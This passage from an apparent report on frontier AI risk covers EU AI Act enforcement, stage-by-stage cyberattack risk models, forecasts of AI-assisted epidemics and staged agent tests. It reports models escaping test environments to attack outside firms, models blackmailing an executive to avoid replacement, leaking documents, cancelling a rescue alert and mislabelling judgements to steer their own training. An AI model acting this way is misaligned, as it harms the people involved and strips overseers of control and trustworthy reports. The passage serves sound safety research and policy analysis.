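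The opposing worry is that companies and regulators give little attention to risks that are not on the list. The Act aims to protect Europeans' fundamental rights as well as their safety (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026), but the four listed risks do not include loss of privacy or discrimination, for example. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) does name threats to fundamental rights alongside the four. But the European Commission reports that a special meeting of the Scientific Panel in October 2026 was about loss of control, the monitoring of models and AI self-improvement.

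There is very little public evidence that providers have found systemic risks beyond the four. Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's framework includes one. The reports that providers send to the AI Office for each model might, but providers have to publish at most summaries of them. xAI signed the safety chapter, which explicitly mentions non-consensual intimate images, months before Grok began producing them on X. It is not publicly known whether xAI ever put that risk through the procedure.

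OpenAI's list was even shorter three months before the Code appeared, so the Code did not cause this narrowness. The Code may prolong it, though, because a company that has dealt with the four required headings can look thorough. One remedy would be to make providers publish the candidate risks they rejected, with a reason for each, so that outsiders could dispute those reasons. The most demanding duties currently depend on what providers declare about themselves, according to an open letter to EU leaders summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

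A later incident supports the Code's choice of risk categories but also shows their limits. In July 2026, two months after publishing a framework that listed loss of control, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The Code requires providers to consider loss of control, but they have to work out for themselves how it could happen. OpenAI's public framework contains no scenario in which a model escapes while engineers are testing it.

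### The Commission's powers and the dispute over testing

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lawyer told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a provider solely for refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers.

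Lawyers disagree about how far these powers go. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. Under the Act, the Commission can do more than fine a provider for past conduct. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It depends on the provider to act, but can fine one that does not comply.

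The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received requests, MLex reports. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had both broken into outside organisations during tests, had also given the Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By late November, the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessments since, Uuk writes.

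On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

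Any case would have to deal with the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service, which does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The models in these incidents were supposed to be in closed test environments, but they reached real systems. Scannell considers it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market.

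The Commission has also suggested a broader reading, telling MLex that a company's internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He said the Act needs updating if the exemption covers such incidents.

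If the Act applies only once a model has escaped and done damage, a provider has no legal duty to assess the risk of escape beforehand. If internal use is enough for the Act to apply, the provider must assess that risk before the test begins. Signatories of the Code have already accepted that they should assess risks throughout development, including before release. But the Code exists to help companies comply with the Act, so it can't extend the Act to testing that the Act exempts.

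## Modelling AI-assisted cyberattacks step by step

The EU's Code requires providers to estimate how likely and how severe a cyberattack carried out with their model's help would be. In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI published one way to do this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They built nine risk models, each of which calculates the expected yearly damage, in dollars, from one kind of attack.

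Most developers set thresholds only for what an AI model can do. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a paper from the same group, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that a capability score should be the starting point of a risk estimate. An AI model that solves hard security puzzles does damage only if somebody uses it against a target and the attack works.

### Choosing an attacker, a target and an aim

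Each risk model covers one kind of attacker, one kind of target and one kind of attack. The researchers took the attackers from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from amateurs to the best state services. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, counts 560 possible combinations. The researchers dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence companies, as well as near-duplicates and attacks in which they expected AI to make little difference. They favoured attacks that were already common. The nine that remained include invoice fraud by an amateur, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of electricity networks, and espionage by a leading state.

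Government and industry bodies ask developers for similar descriptions. In its guidance on the misuse of dual-use models, which can serve both helpful and harmful ends, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks developers to build threat profiles, which essentially describe who might misuse a model and for what. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies write detailed threat scenarios covering the attacker, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact. It also suggests looking for bottlenecks, the stages at which help from AI would matter most.

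### Three ways to draw an attack

Suppose criminal groups steal patient records from dental clinics and demand money for not publishing them. An analyst could draw this in three ways.

A fault tree puts the harm at the top, such as a clinic paying a ransom, and works backward to its causes. A group must get in, reach the records, copy them and persuade the owner to pay. The branches below "get in" may show alternatives, such as going through an employee or through a supplier. If each of these two routes has a one in ten chance of working, and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.1 + 0.1 − (0.1 × 0.1), or 19%.

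An event tree starts with an event and traces what could follow. If a group breaks into a system that holds dental records, the first question is whether anyone notices. If no one does, the next is whether the group can read the records. Each answer opens a new branch, and the branches end in outcomes that range from the attackers gaining nothing to thousands of dental histories being published online.

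A bow-tie diagram combines the two. The event, here the break-in, is in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst draws safeguards across the lines that connect these to the event. Staff training goes on the left because it may prevent a break-in, and encryption of the records goes on the right because it limits the damage from one. The diagram makes it easy for a clinic to see if it has spent its whole budget on one side.

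Murray and colleagues worked backward from the harm, much as in a fault tree. They took their stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access, and left out any tactic that an attack could succeed without. They then arranged the stages in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it.

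### Four stages at a dental clinic

These invented figures show how a group's chance of success changes when AI makes each stage a fifth more likely to succeed, and when it helps with every stage except the payment.

| Stage | Without AI | AI helps at every stage | AI helps at all but the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get in | 20% | 24% | 24% |
| Reach the records | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Copy them | 50% | 60% | 60% |
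| Get paid | 20% | 24% | 20% |
| **All four** | **1%** | **2.1%** | **1.7%** |

Each improvement in the middle column is modest, but together they double the chance of success. Even if AI made the first three stages certain to succeed, only one attack in five would end in a payment, because four in five owners would still refuse to pay.

The analyst calculates expected harm by multiplying the probability that an attack succeeds by the number of attacks and the damage from each success. Ten groups that each attack 20 clinics a year, with a 1% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success, cause an expected $1 million of damage a year. If the groups use AI at every stage, the expected damage rises to $2.1 million. If AI also saves them enough time to attack 30 clinics each, it rises to $3.1 million.

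This multiplication is legitimate in a way that the multiplication of FMEA scores is not, because probabilities, attacks and dollars are real quantities. But it goes wrong if the stages are not independent and the analyst treats them as if they were. Suppose half the clinics are careless about security and half are careful:

| Stage | Careless clinics | Careful clinics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
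| Get in | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Reach the records | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Copy them | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Get paid | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **All four** | **4.48%** | **0.04%** | **2.26%** |

The averages for the four stages are the same as before, but the chance of success without AI has more than doubled because most of the clinics that the groups get into are careless ones, where the later stages are easy too. Dependence between stages can also lower the chance of success. For example, an AI tool that tries many things quickly may get in more often but set off an alarm, which makes the later stages harder.

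Analysts can fix this by asking how often a group reaches the records at clinics it has already got into, which in this example is about 73% of the time, not 50%. Murray and colleagues phrased their questions to the experts this way, but they did not model every connection. More criminals would presumably take up an attack that succeeds more often, and the companion paper acknowledges that the calculation leaves this out.

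### Ransomware without AI

In the most detailed example that Murray and colleagues publish, attackers copy the data of a company with roughly 75 to 250 employees, encrypt its files, and demand money both to unlock the files and to keep the data private. The researchers first used police and industry reports and an expert's review to estimate the risk if AI gave attackers no real help. They treated two preparatory stages as certain to succeed and estimated the other nine as follows.

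| Stage | Most likely chance of success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running their own software there | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 25–90% |
| Finding the important systems | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gathering the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Staying in contact with their software | 90% | 80–100% |
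| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 60–90% |

Each stage succeeds at least half the time, but an attack gets through all nine only 6.4% of the time. The researchers assumed ten criminal groups, 200 attempts per group per year and about $0.8 million of damage per successful attack, for a total of $102 million a year. Most of the damage is the cost of recovery, about $650,000 per company. The ransom adds $165,000 on average, because about 70% of victims don't pay.

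### Where the estimates of AI's help came from

There are no records of how often attackers succeed with AI models that do not exist yet, so Murray and colleagues tied their estimates to two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, contest exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people had reported for a reward. For each stage, the researchers picked a task and asked how likely the attackers would be to succeed if they had full use of an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

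They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked only on the small-company ransomware model, which had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of difficulty. Each expert therefore had to supply 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, then discuss them with the others and revise them. (Structured procedures of this kind are known as expert elicitation.)

For the other eight risk models, the researchers replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it five roles, including a malware analyst and a network defence specialist. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

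Eight of the nine models relied on simulated experts alone, while both human and simulated experts made estimates for the ransomware model. There, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also sometimes judged that an AI model able to solve a harder task would help attackers less. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls simulated experts promising but unreliable in certain respects, and recommends using them in the same structured procedures as people.

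Some benchmarks are also only weakly related to the attack stage they are used to model. The researchers used Cybench to estimate whether a victim would pay, partly because some of its tasks involve encryption. They acknowledge that neither benchmark suits ransom negotiations, and many of the human experts doubted that skill at security puzzles is much evidence of skill at extortion.

### Results and their range

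Murray and colleagues calculated the risk with the best AI available in autumn 2025 and with a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. With the 2025 AI, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most in amateur invoice fraud, where AI helps to research victims and write personal messages. In some scenarios AI mainly raised the number of attacks, and in others it mainly raised the chance of success or the damage.

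Expected damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But part of the fall occurred because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the researchers had used for the world without AI, which excluded the rare, very large losses that raise an average.

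To find the uncertainty in a total, the researchers used Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each quantity from one expert's range, calculates the damage, and repeats this many thousands of times. For ransomware against small companies, using the simulated experts' estimates, the results were:

| Level of AI | Most likely annual damage | Range containing 90% of results |
|---|---|---|
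| Best of autumn 2025 | $103 million | $9 million to $1.7 billion |
| Solves every benchmark task | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The $103 million can't be compared directly with the earlier $102 million to judge whether AI made a difference, because the earlier figure is a product of best guesses, while the simulation combines whole ranges. The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom, too wide for a company to tell whether it is above or below a limit of, say, $500 million. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using them to compare risks and decide where to look first.

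### From a warning to a Critical finding

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published in the same month as the risk models, reported that scores on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company expected the trend to continue and said it would plan as though each new model could reach "High", the second-highest level in its framework. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that AI models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over a tenth of the time in early 2024.

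In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, OpenAI's Fouad Matin said that models could now work for long periods, which made brute-force attacks possible. He added that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily."

Less than nine months later, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that with suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems, without a human directing it at every stage. No earlier model had reached this level. The December warning was right about the direction of progress, which went one level beyond what OpenAI had said it was planning for.

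The finding is less informative about the SaferAI estimates, because it concerns what Astra can do, not how much damage anyone has done with it. But it shows a limit of the method. The scale ends at an AI model that solves every task in two benchmarks, and the description of Astra suggests abilities that such tasks may not measure. Estimating the risk from Astra would require harder benchmarks and a new round of questions to experts.

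The risk also depends on whether attackers can get access to the AI. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could use everything an AI model can do, since determined people could still get around most safeguards in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose to restrict Astra's strongest cyber functions. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the chance that attackers get access as a factor once safeguards improve. If only a quarter of the groups that attack dental clinics could get full use of the AI, the average chance of success would rise from 1% to about 1.3%, rather than to 2.1%.

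The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models fell outside the nine SaferAI scenarios, in which the attacker is always a person or a group of people. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for urgent work on safeguards. Experts had told the SaferAI researchers that an AI agent might be the attacker, but the companion paper described such new scenarios as probably a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. The incident came seven months later. The judgement may still be correct if risk is measured in dollars, since ordinary cybercrime is so costly. But a team that picks its scenarios mainly from past attacks will tend to miss the first attack of a new kind.

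### Do precise numbers conceal guesses?

The $102 million figure depends on an estimate of ten criminal groups, which the researchers reached through a chain of assumptions. They supposed that the three largest ransomware organisations had 150 partners each and five others had 50 each, for a total of 700. They guessed that about 200 of these were groups of the right size, that 40% of those attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of the remainder both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of what was left got in through a software flaw. This leaves roughly ten groups, and the researchers give a range of one to 40.

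The benchmark scores also involve guesses. The best AI system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in the researchers' order of difficulty. For their calculation, the researchers treated the system as though it could solve only the 14 easiest tasks.

Murray and colleagues reply that explicit guesses can be corrected. Their appendices list all of these assumptions, so a reader who knows that there are 300 partners, not 700, can change the number and see how the result changes. Nobody can do that with a statement that AI "significantly" increases the risk. The discussion among the nine experts also shows how estimating a number can reveal a disagreement that researchers could then investigate. Some thought AI would hardly increase the number of ransomware groups, because the main obstacle for newcomers is getting established criminals to accept them.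 Others thought newcomers could manage alone.

The companion paper describes a test of whether reviewers notice errors. The researchers secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. The test had only one reviewer, but he could not have caught such errors if the estimates had been words like "likely".

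The reply is most convincing for the estimates without AI, which the researchers themselves compared with published figures. Their assumptions imply about $600 million a year in ransoms worldwide, and the analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The effect of AI is much harder to check. Ransom payments in 2024 were more than a third lower than the year before, and changes of that size could easily hide a moderate increase caused by AI. Defenders also use AI, and the SaferAI calculations leave out their response.

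Experiments could replace some of the guesses. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, half with AI tools and half without. Such a trial directly measures how much AI helps, but only for the models that exist at the time and the people who take part. Researchers cannot run one in which a state's best hackers spy on a real weapons manufacturer.

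There is hardly any experience with which to correct guesses about the most extreme attacks. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* lists a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on catastrophic attacks on the US power grid. A catastrophic attack would have to leave around 100 million people without electricity for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far.

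## Expert forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) used people's judgement to estimate the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, because nobody can estimate it by counting past ones. The institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, asked 68 people how likely a large human-caused epidemic was and how their answers would change if large language models (LLMs) became better at biology. One of the advances it asked about happened before it published the answers.

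### The people and the questions

The institute recruited 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories, think tank researchers, and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent deliberate and accidental outbreaks. Twenty-seven of the experts said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. The superforecasters had done well in tournaments on geopolitical questions, so their record was mostly in subjects other than biosecurity.

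According to *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute invited about 1,500 experts, so only 3% completed the survey. The institute had told them to expect five to 15 hours of work. The post concludes that the results should not change anyone's views much. People who spend ten hours on such a survey may well worry more about epidemics than people who ignore the invitation. But the superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their record rather than their interest in biology, gave similar answers, which makes it less likely that a few worried volunteers produced the result.

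Everyone forecast the likelihood of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They then answered conditional questions about how likely the epidemic would be if something else happened first, such as one of 13 possible advances in AI that the institute described. In one of these, AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about problems in virology experiments.

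For other questions, about safeguards, respondents first assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. They then assumed that AI companies kept their strongest models closed, so that nobody could download and alter them, and protected them against attempts to bypass their refusals. They also assumed that large economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

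| What the experts supposed | Median probability of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both kinds of safeguard | 0.4% |

The middle two rows are in an odd order. The experts' median was higher for the test score than for people's ability to make a virus, even though the score is only indirect evidence of that ability. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to rely much on the second digit of any of these numbers.

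### What a fivefold increase means

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is fivefold, or 1.2 percentage points. Out of 1,000 years like 2028, the number with such an epidemic would rise from three to 15. This small absolute change matters because the harm is so large. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the minimum for an epidemic to count, expected deaths rise from 300 a year to 1,500. If each probability stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one epidemic would rise from 3% to 14%.

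The safeguards reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes almost 90% of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the original 0.3%. In 2025, TIME reported the 0.4% as a reduction from 1.5%, but the experts gave those two figures under different assumptions.

The fivefold increase is also an increase in the median estimate, and individual experts may have changed their estimates by different amounts. For example, one expert might go from 0.1% to 1.5%, another might stay at 0.3%, and a third might go from 1% to 2%. The median estimate would then rise fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, although the median of the three individual changes would be only a twofold increase.

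The 0.3% is an overall forecast, so it already allows for the chance that AI will improve. A consistent forecaster's overall probability is an average of the risk with the test result and the risk without it, weighted by how likely the result is:

overall risk = p × (risk with the result) + (1 − p) × (risk without it)

A respondent who answers 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the result occurs can give the result at most a one in five chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% already equals 0.3%. Most respondents did consider the result unlikely.

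### A result that came years early

Most respondents thought AI would not match the best virology team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that tries to prevent pandemics, to compare models with teams of virologists. They found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025. According to TIME, the respondents made their forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025, without knowing that a SecureBio scientist was testing AI systems on the same questions.

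A company that had used the median forecast to schedule its safeguards would have been more than five years late. Evidently, neither knowledge of virology nor a good record in geopolitical forecasting helped people predict how fast AI would improve. This is only one missed date, but it suggests that developers should test for a capability when they can, rather than ask experts when it will arrive. Experts can still judge what the consequences of the capability would be. A capability threshold like those in OpenAI's framework works no matter when a model reaches it, provided that someone keeps running the test.

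The 1.5% forecast may include more than the effect of AI passing the test, because a conditional forecast reflects everything people expect to accompany an event, not only what the event causes. Someone who expects the result in the 2030s, and has to imagine it happening in early 2026, may also imagine that AI is advancing quickly in every other respect. A consistent forecaster who learned only that AI had passed the test would move to 1.5%, but the early result does not necessarily mean that the risk is now that high.

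A later survey gives some reason for doubt. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the institute questioned a separate sample of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after the test result had become public. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though they could also count outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. But some of them may not have known about the test result, and they were not the people who had forecast 1.5%. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the original experts again, which would be a better check.

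### Structured elicitation

The SaferAI researchers questioned their nine cybersecurity experts using structured elicitation. Its best-known form is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert first makes an estimate alone, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person. A facilitator then shows everyone the group's estimates and reasons, without names. Experts who learn something from those reasons can revise their estimates privately, without admitting a mistake in front of colleagues. After one or more such rounds, the facilitator combines the estimates, whether or not the experts agree.

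*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an earlier tournament run by the institute, in which participants made their own forecasts and then joined separate online groups for superforecasters and experts. But *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the organisers moved the questions on catastrophic pathogens to separate surveys and didn't ask for reasons, because a written explanation of how an epidemic could start might help someone cause one. The organisers were right to be careful, but participants lost the chance to correct one another's reasoning on those questions.

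How a facilitator combines estimates also matters, because people disagree widely about rare events. In the later survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk for 2028 at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is 200 times as high. Suppose five people answer 0.005%, 0.05%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, but the ordinary average is almost 2.3%, mostly because of the 10% answer. Neither measure is simply wrong, because the median keeps one careless answer from distorting the result but also ignores how high the highest estimate is.

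Three months later, 65 of the 77 experts answered again after seeing the result of a laboratory trial and one another's forecasts. Parry and colleagues report that the range of forecasts narrowed considerably. The survey can't separate the effect of the trial, which was the only new evidence, from the effect of experts moving towards the group's view.

### Why nobody can check the 0.3%

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. Influenza returns every year, so researchers can compare forecasts of it with what happened. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) made this comparison for one season in one place and found that experts predicted the dominant type of influenza more accurately than a computer model did. However, two questions about a single season are too few to show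 much about the experts' skill in general.

Forecasts of a large human-caused epidemic would take far longer to check. Someone who puts the probability for 2028 at 0.3% gives a 99.7% chance of no such epidemic that year, and someone who puts it at 1.5% gives a 98.5% chance. A year without one would therefore favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.012. It would take about 190 such years to favour it by ten to one, and the risk would have changed many times by then. An epidemic in 2028 would favour the higher forecast by five to one, which is still not conclusive.

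Researchers can instead score people on related questions that resolve soon. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 respondents who had best predicted the laboratory trial. Their median forecast for the epidemic was 0.18%, not far below the whole group's 0.3%, and they too disagreed widely. Selecting the people who best predicted the trial therefore did little to settle how likely the epidemic was.

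Another check is to build the estimate from parts, as the SaferAI researchers did for cyberattacks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines past cases, expert judgement and a simple model of lone attackers. It estimates that such attackers' yearly chance of causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gave many more science graduates the necessary skills. This would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The probabilities are similar to the institute's but do not independently confirm them, because this model also relies on expert judgement. The British government avoided this difficulty by not assigning probabilities to its scenarios for AI in 2030.

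### Does a good test score mean real help?

The institute's main condition was a test score, and people can do well on a test of laboratory knowledge without being able to work in a laboratory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) described research on AI and biological risk as immature and often speculative. Two larger studies of novices have appeared since, and their results seem to conflict.

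Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little biological experience eight sets of computer-based tasks. Some could use several AI models, and others had only the internet. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, while accuracy rose about 3.4 times. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, and experts without AI scored 22.2%. These scores are low partly because each question has several correct answers and a person must find them all.

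The AI models working alone often did even better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Almost 90% of the novices with AI reported no difficulty with the models' safeguards. The tasks were done on a computer, so they did not test for laboratory mistakes such as spills, contamination and misreadings, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the benefit would carry over to a laboratory.

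*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that stood in for producing a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to leading AI models with the safety filters switched off, while the other half had only the internet. Neither group had a teacher, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

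The table shows what share of novices the institute's 77 respondents expected to complete all three core tasks in this trial.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people succeeded without AI and four with it. The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. That comparison is uncertain because the survey included only 17 virologists.

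So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these success rates would have detected it only 36% of the time. Some results suggested that AI helped somewhat. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of them completed the easiest core task, compared with 55% of the others. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large benefit unlikely for those models and those novices.

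The models in the trial included o3, which had already matched the best virology team on the test. The experts had associated that level of performance with a fivefold risk, but novices still gained little in the laboratory. This is the best evidence that the experts gave the test score too much weight, at least as a measure of what beginners could do. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next.

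Respondents in the first survey underestimated AI, expecting it to pass the test much later than it did, while those in the second greatly overestimated how much it would help novices. A regulator therefore can't correct such forecasts just by assuming that everything will happen sooner. The trial's result had little effect on the respondents' forecasts of an epidemic. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

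Tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing a job and find hard to put into words, may explain why AI helped so much on a computer and so little in the laboratory. Novices in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows how to hold and handle things. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), warn against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. They and their colleagues at SecureBio argue that some misuse would take only basic laboratory skills.

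Another explanation is that the models' advice was often wrong. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the novices' conversations with the models. They found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice and 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If bad advice held the novices back, the reassuring result may already be out of date, but better models will help less if the novices failed because they lacked manual skill.

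Repeating the trial with current models would help separate these explanations and would also test the experts' forecasts. After they saw the first result, their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

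## Staged tests of AI agents and the incidents that followed

The laboratory trial measured what people can do with a model's help. When a model works as an agent, sending emails or changing files, developers also need to know what it will do when nobody is directing it. Researchers study this with staged tests, in which they create a situation where they fear a model would do harm and see whether it does. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers this much harder than testing abilities, because the tester has to find out whether a model will misbehave given the opportunity.

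Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the best-known example, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. Its researchers tested whether an AI agent would act against the company it worked for, as a disloyal employee might.

### Blackmail in an invented company

The researchers tested 16 models from several developers. They placed each model in a fictional company, gave it a harmless goal and let it send emails without anyone's approval. One goal was a vague instruction to "serve American interests", according to *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

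In the main scenario, the model reads the company's emails and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and replace it with a model that has a different goal. It also learns that the executive is having an affair. Nobody suggests using this information. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Anthropic had already reported such blackmail by its model Claude Opus 4. Willison notes in *Agentic Misalignment* that the company was now emphasising that the problem was not unique to its models.

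These are the study's results for five models, each tested 100 times:

| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

All five are now old models. In other scenarios, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. In another, which the researchers called extremely contrived, an executive was trapped in a dangerously hot server room, and most of the models were willing to cancel the alert that would have brought help.

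### Changing one condition at a time

Either the threat of replacement or the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans could have caused the harmful acts in the main scenario, so the researchers tested each separately. Either one was enough to make some models act harmfully. When the researchers removed both, the models neither blackmailed anyone nor leaked documents, which shows that they were not simply using every secret they found.

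The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider before acting whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. This is evidence against the idea that the model chose blackmail because it recognised a test. But the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. The model's statements about its situation also may not reflect what determines its behaviour.

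*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which models judged whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds in all 18 conversations, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers varied only the sentence that told the judge what would happen to the labels, which isolates a cause more cleanly than earlier experiments did.

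When that sentence said developers would use "non-compliant" examples to train future models out of such behaviour, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When it said they would use "compliant" examples for this instead, the figure fell to 3.3%. The conversations and the correct answers were the same, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference.

### From a test to a prediction

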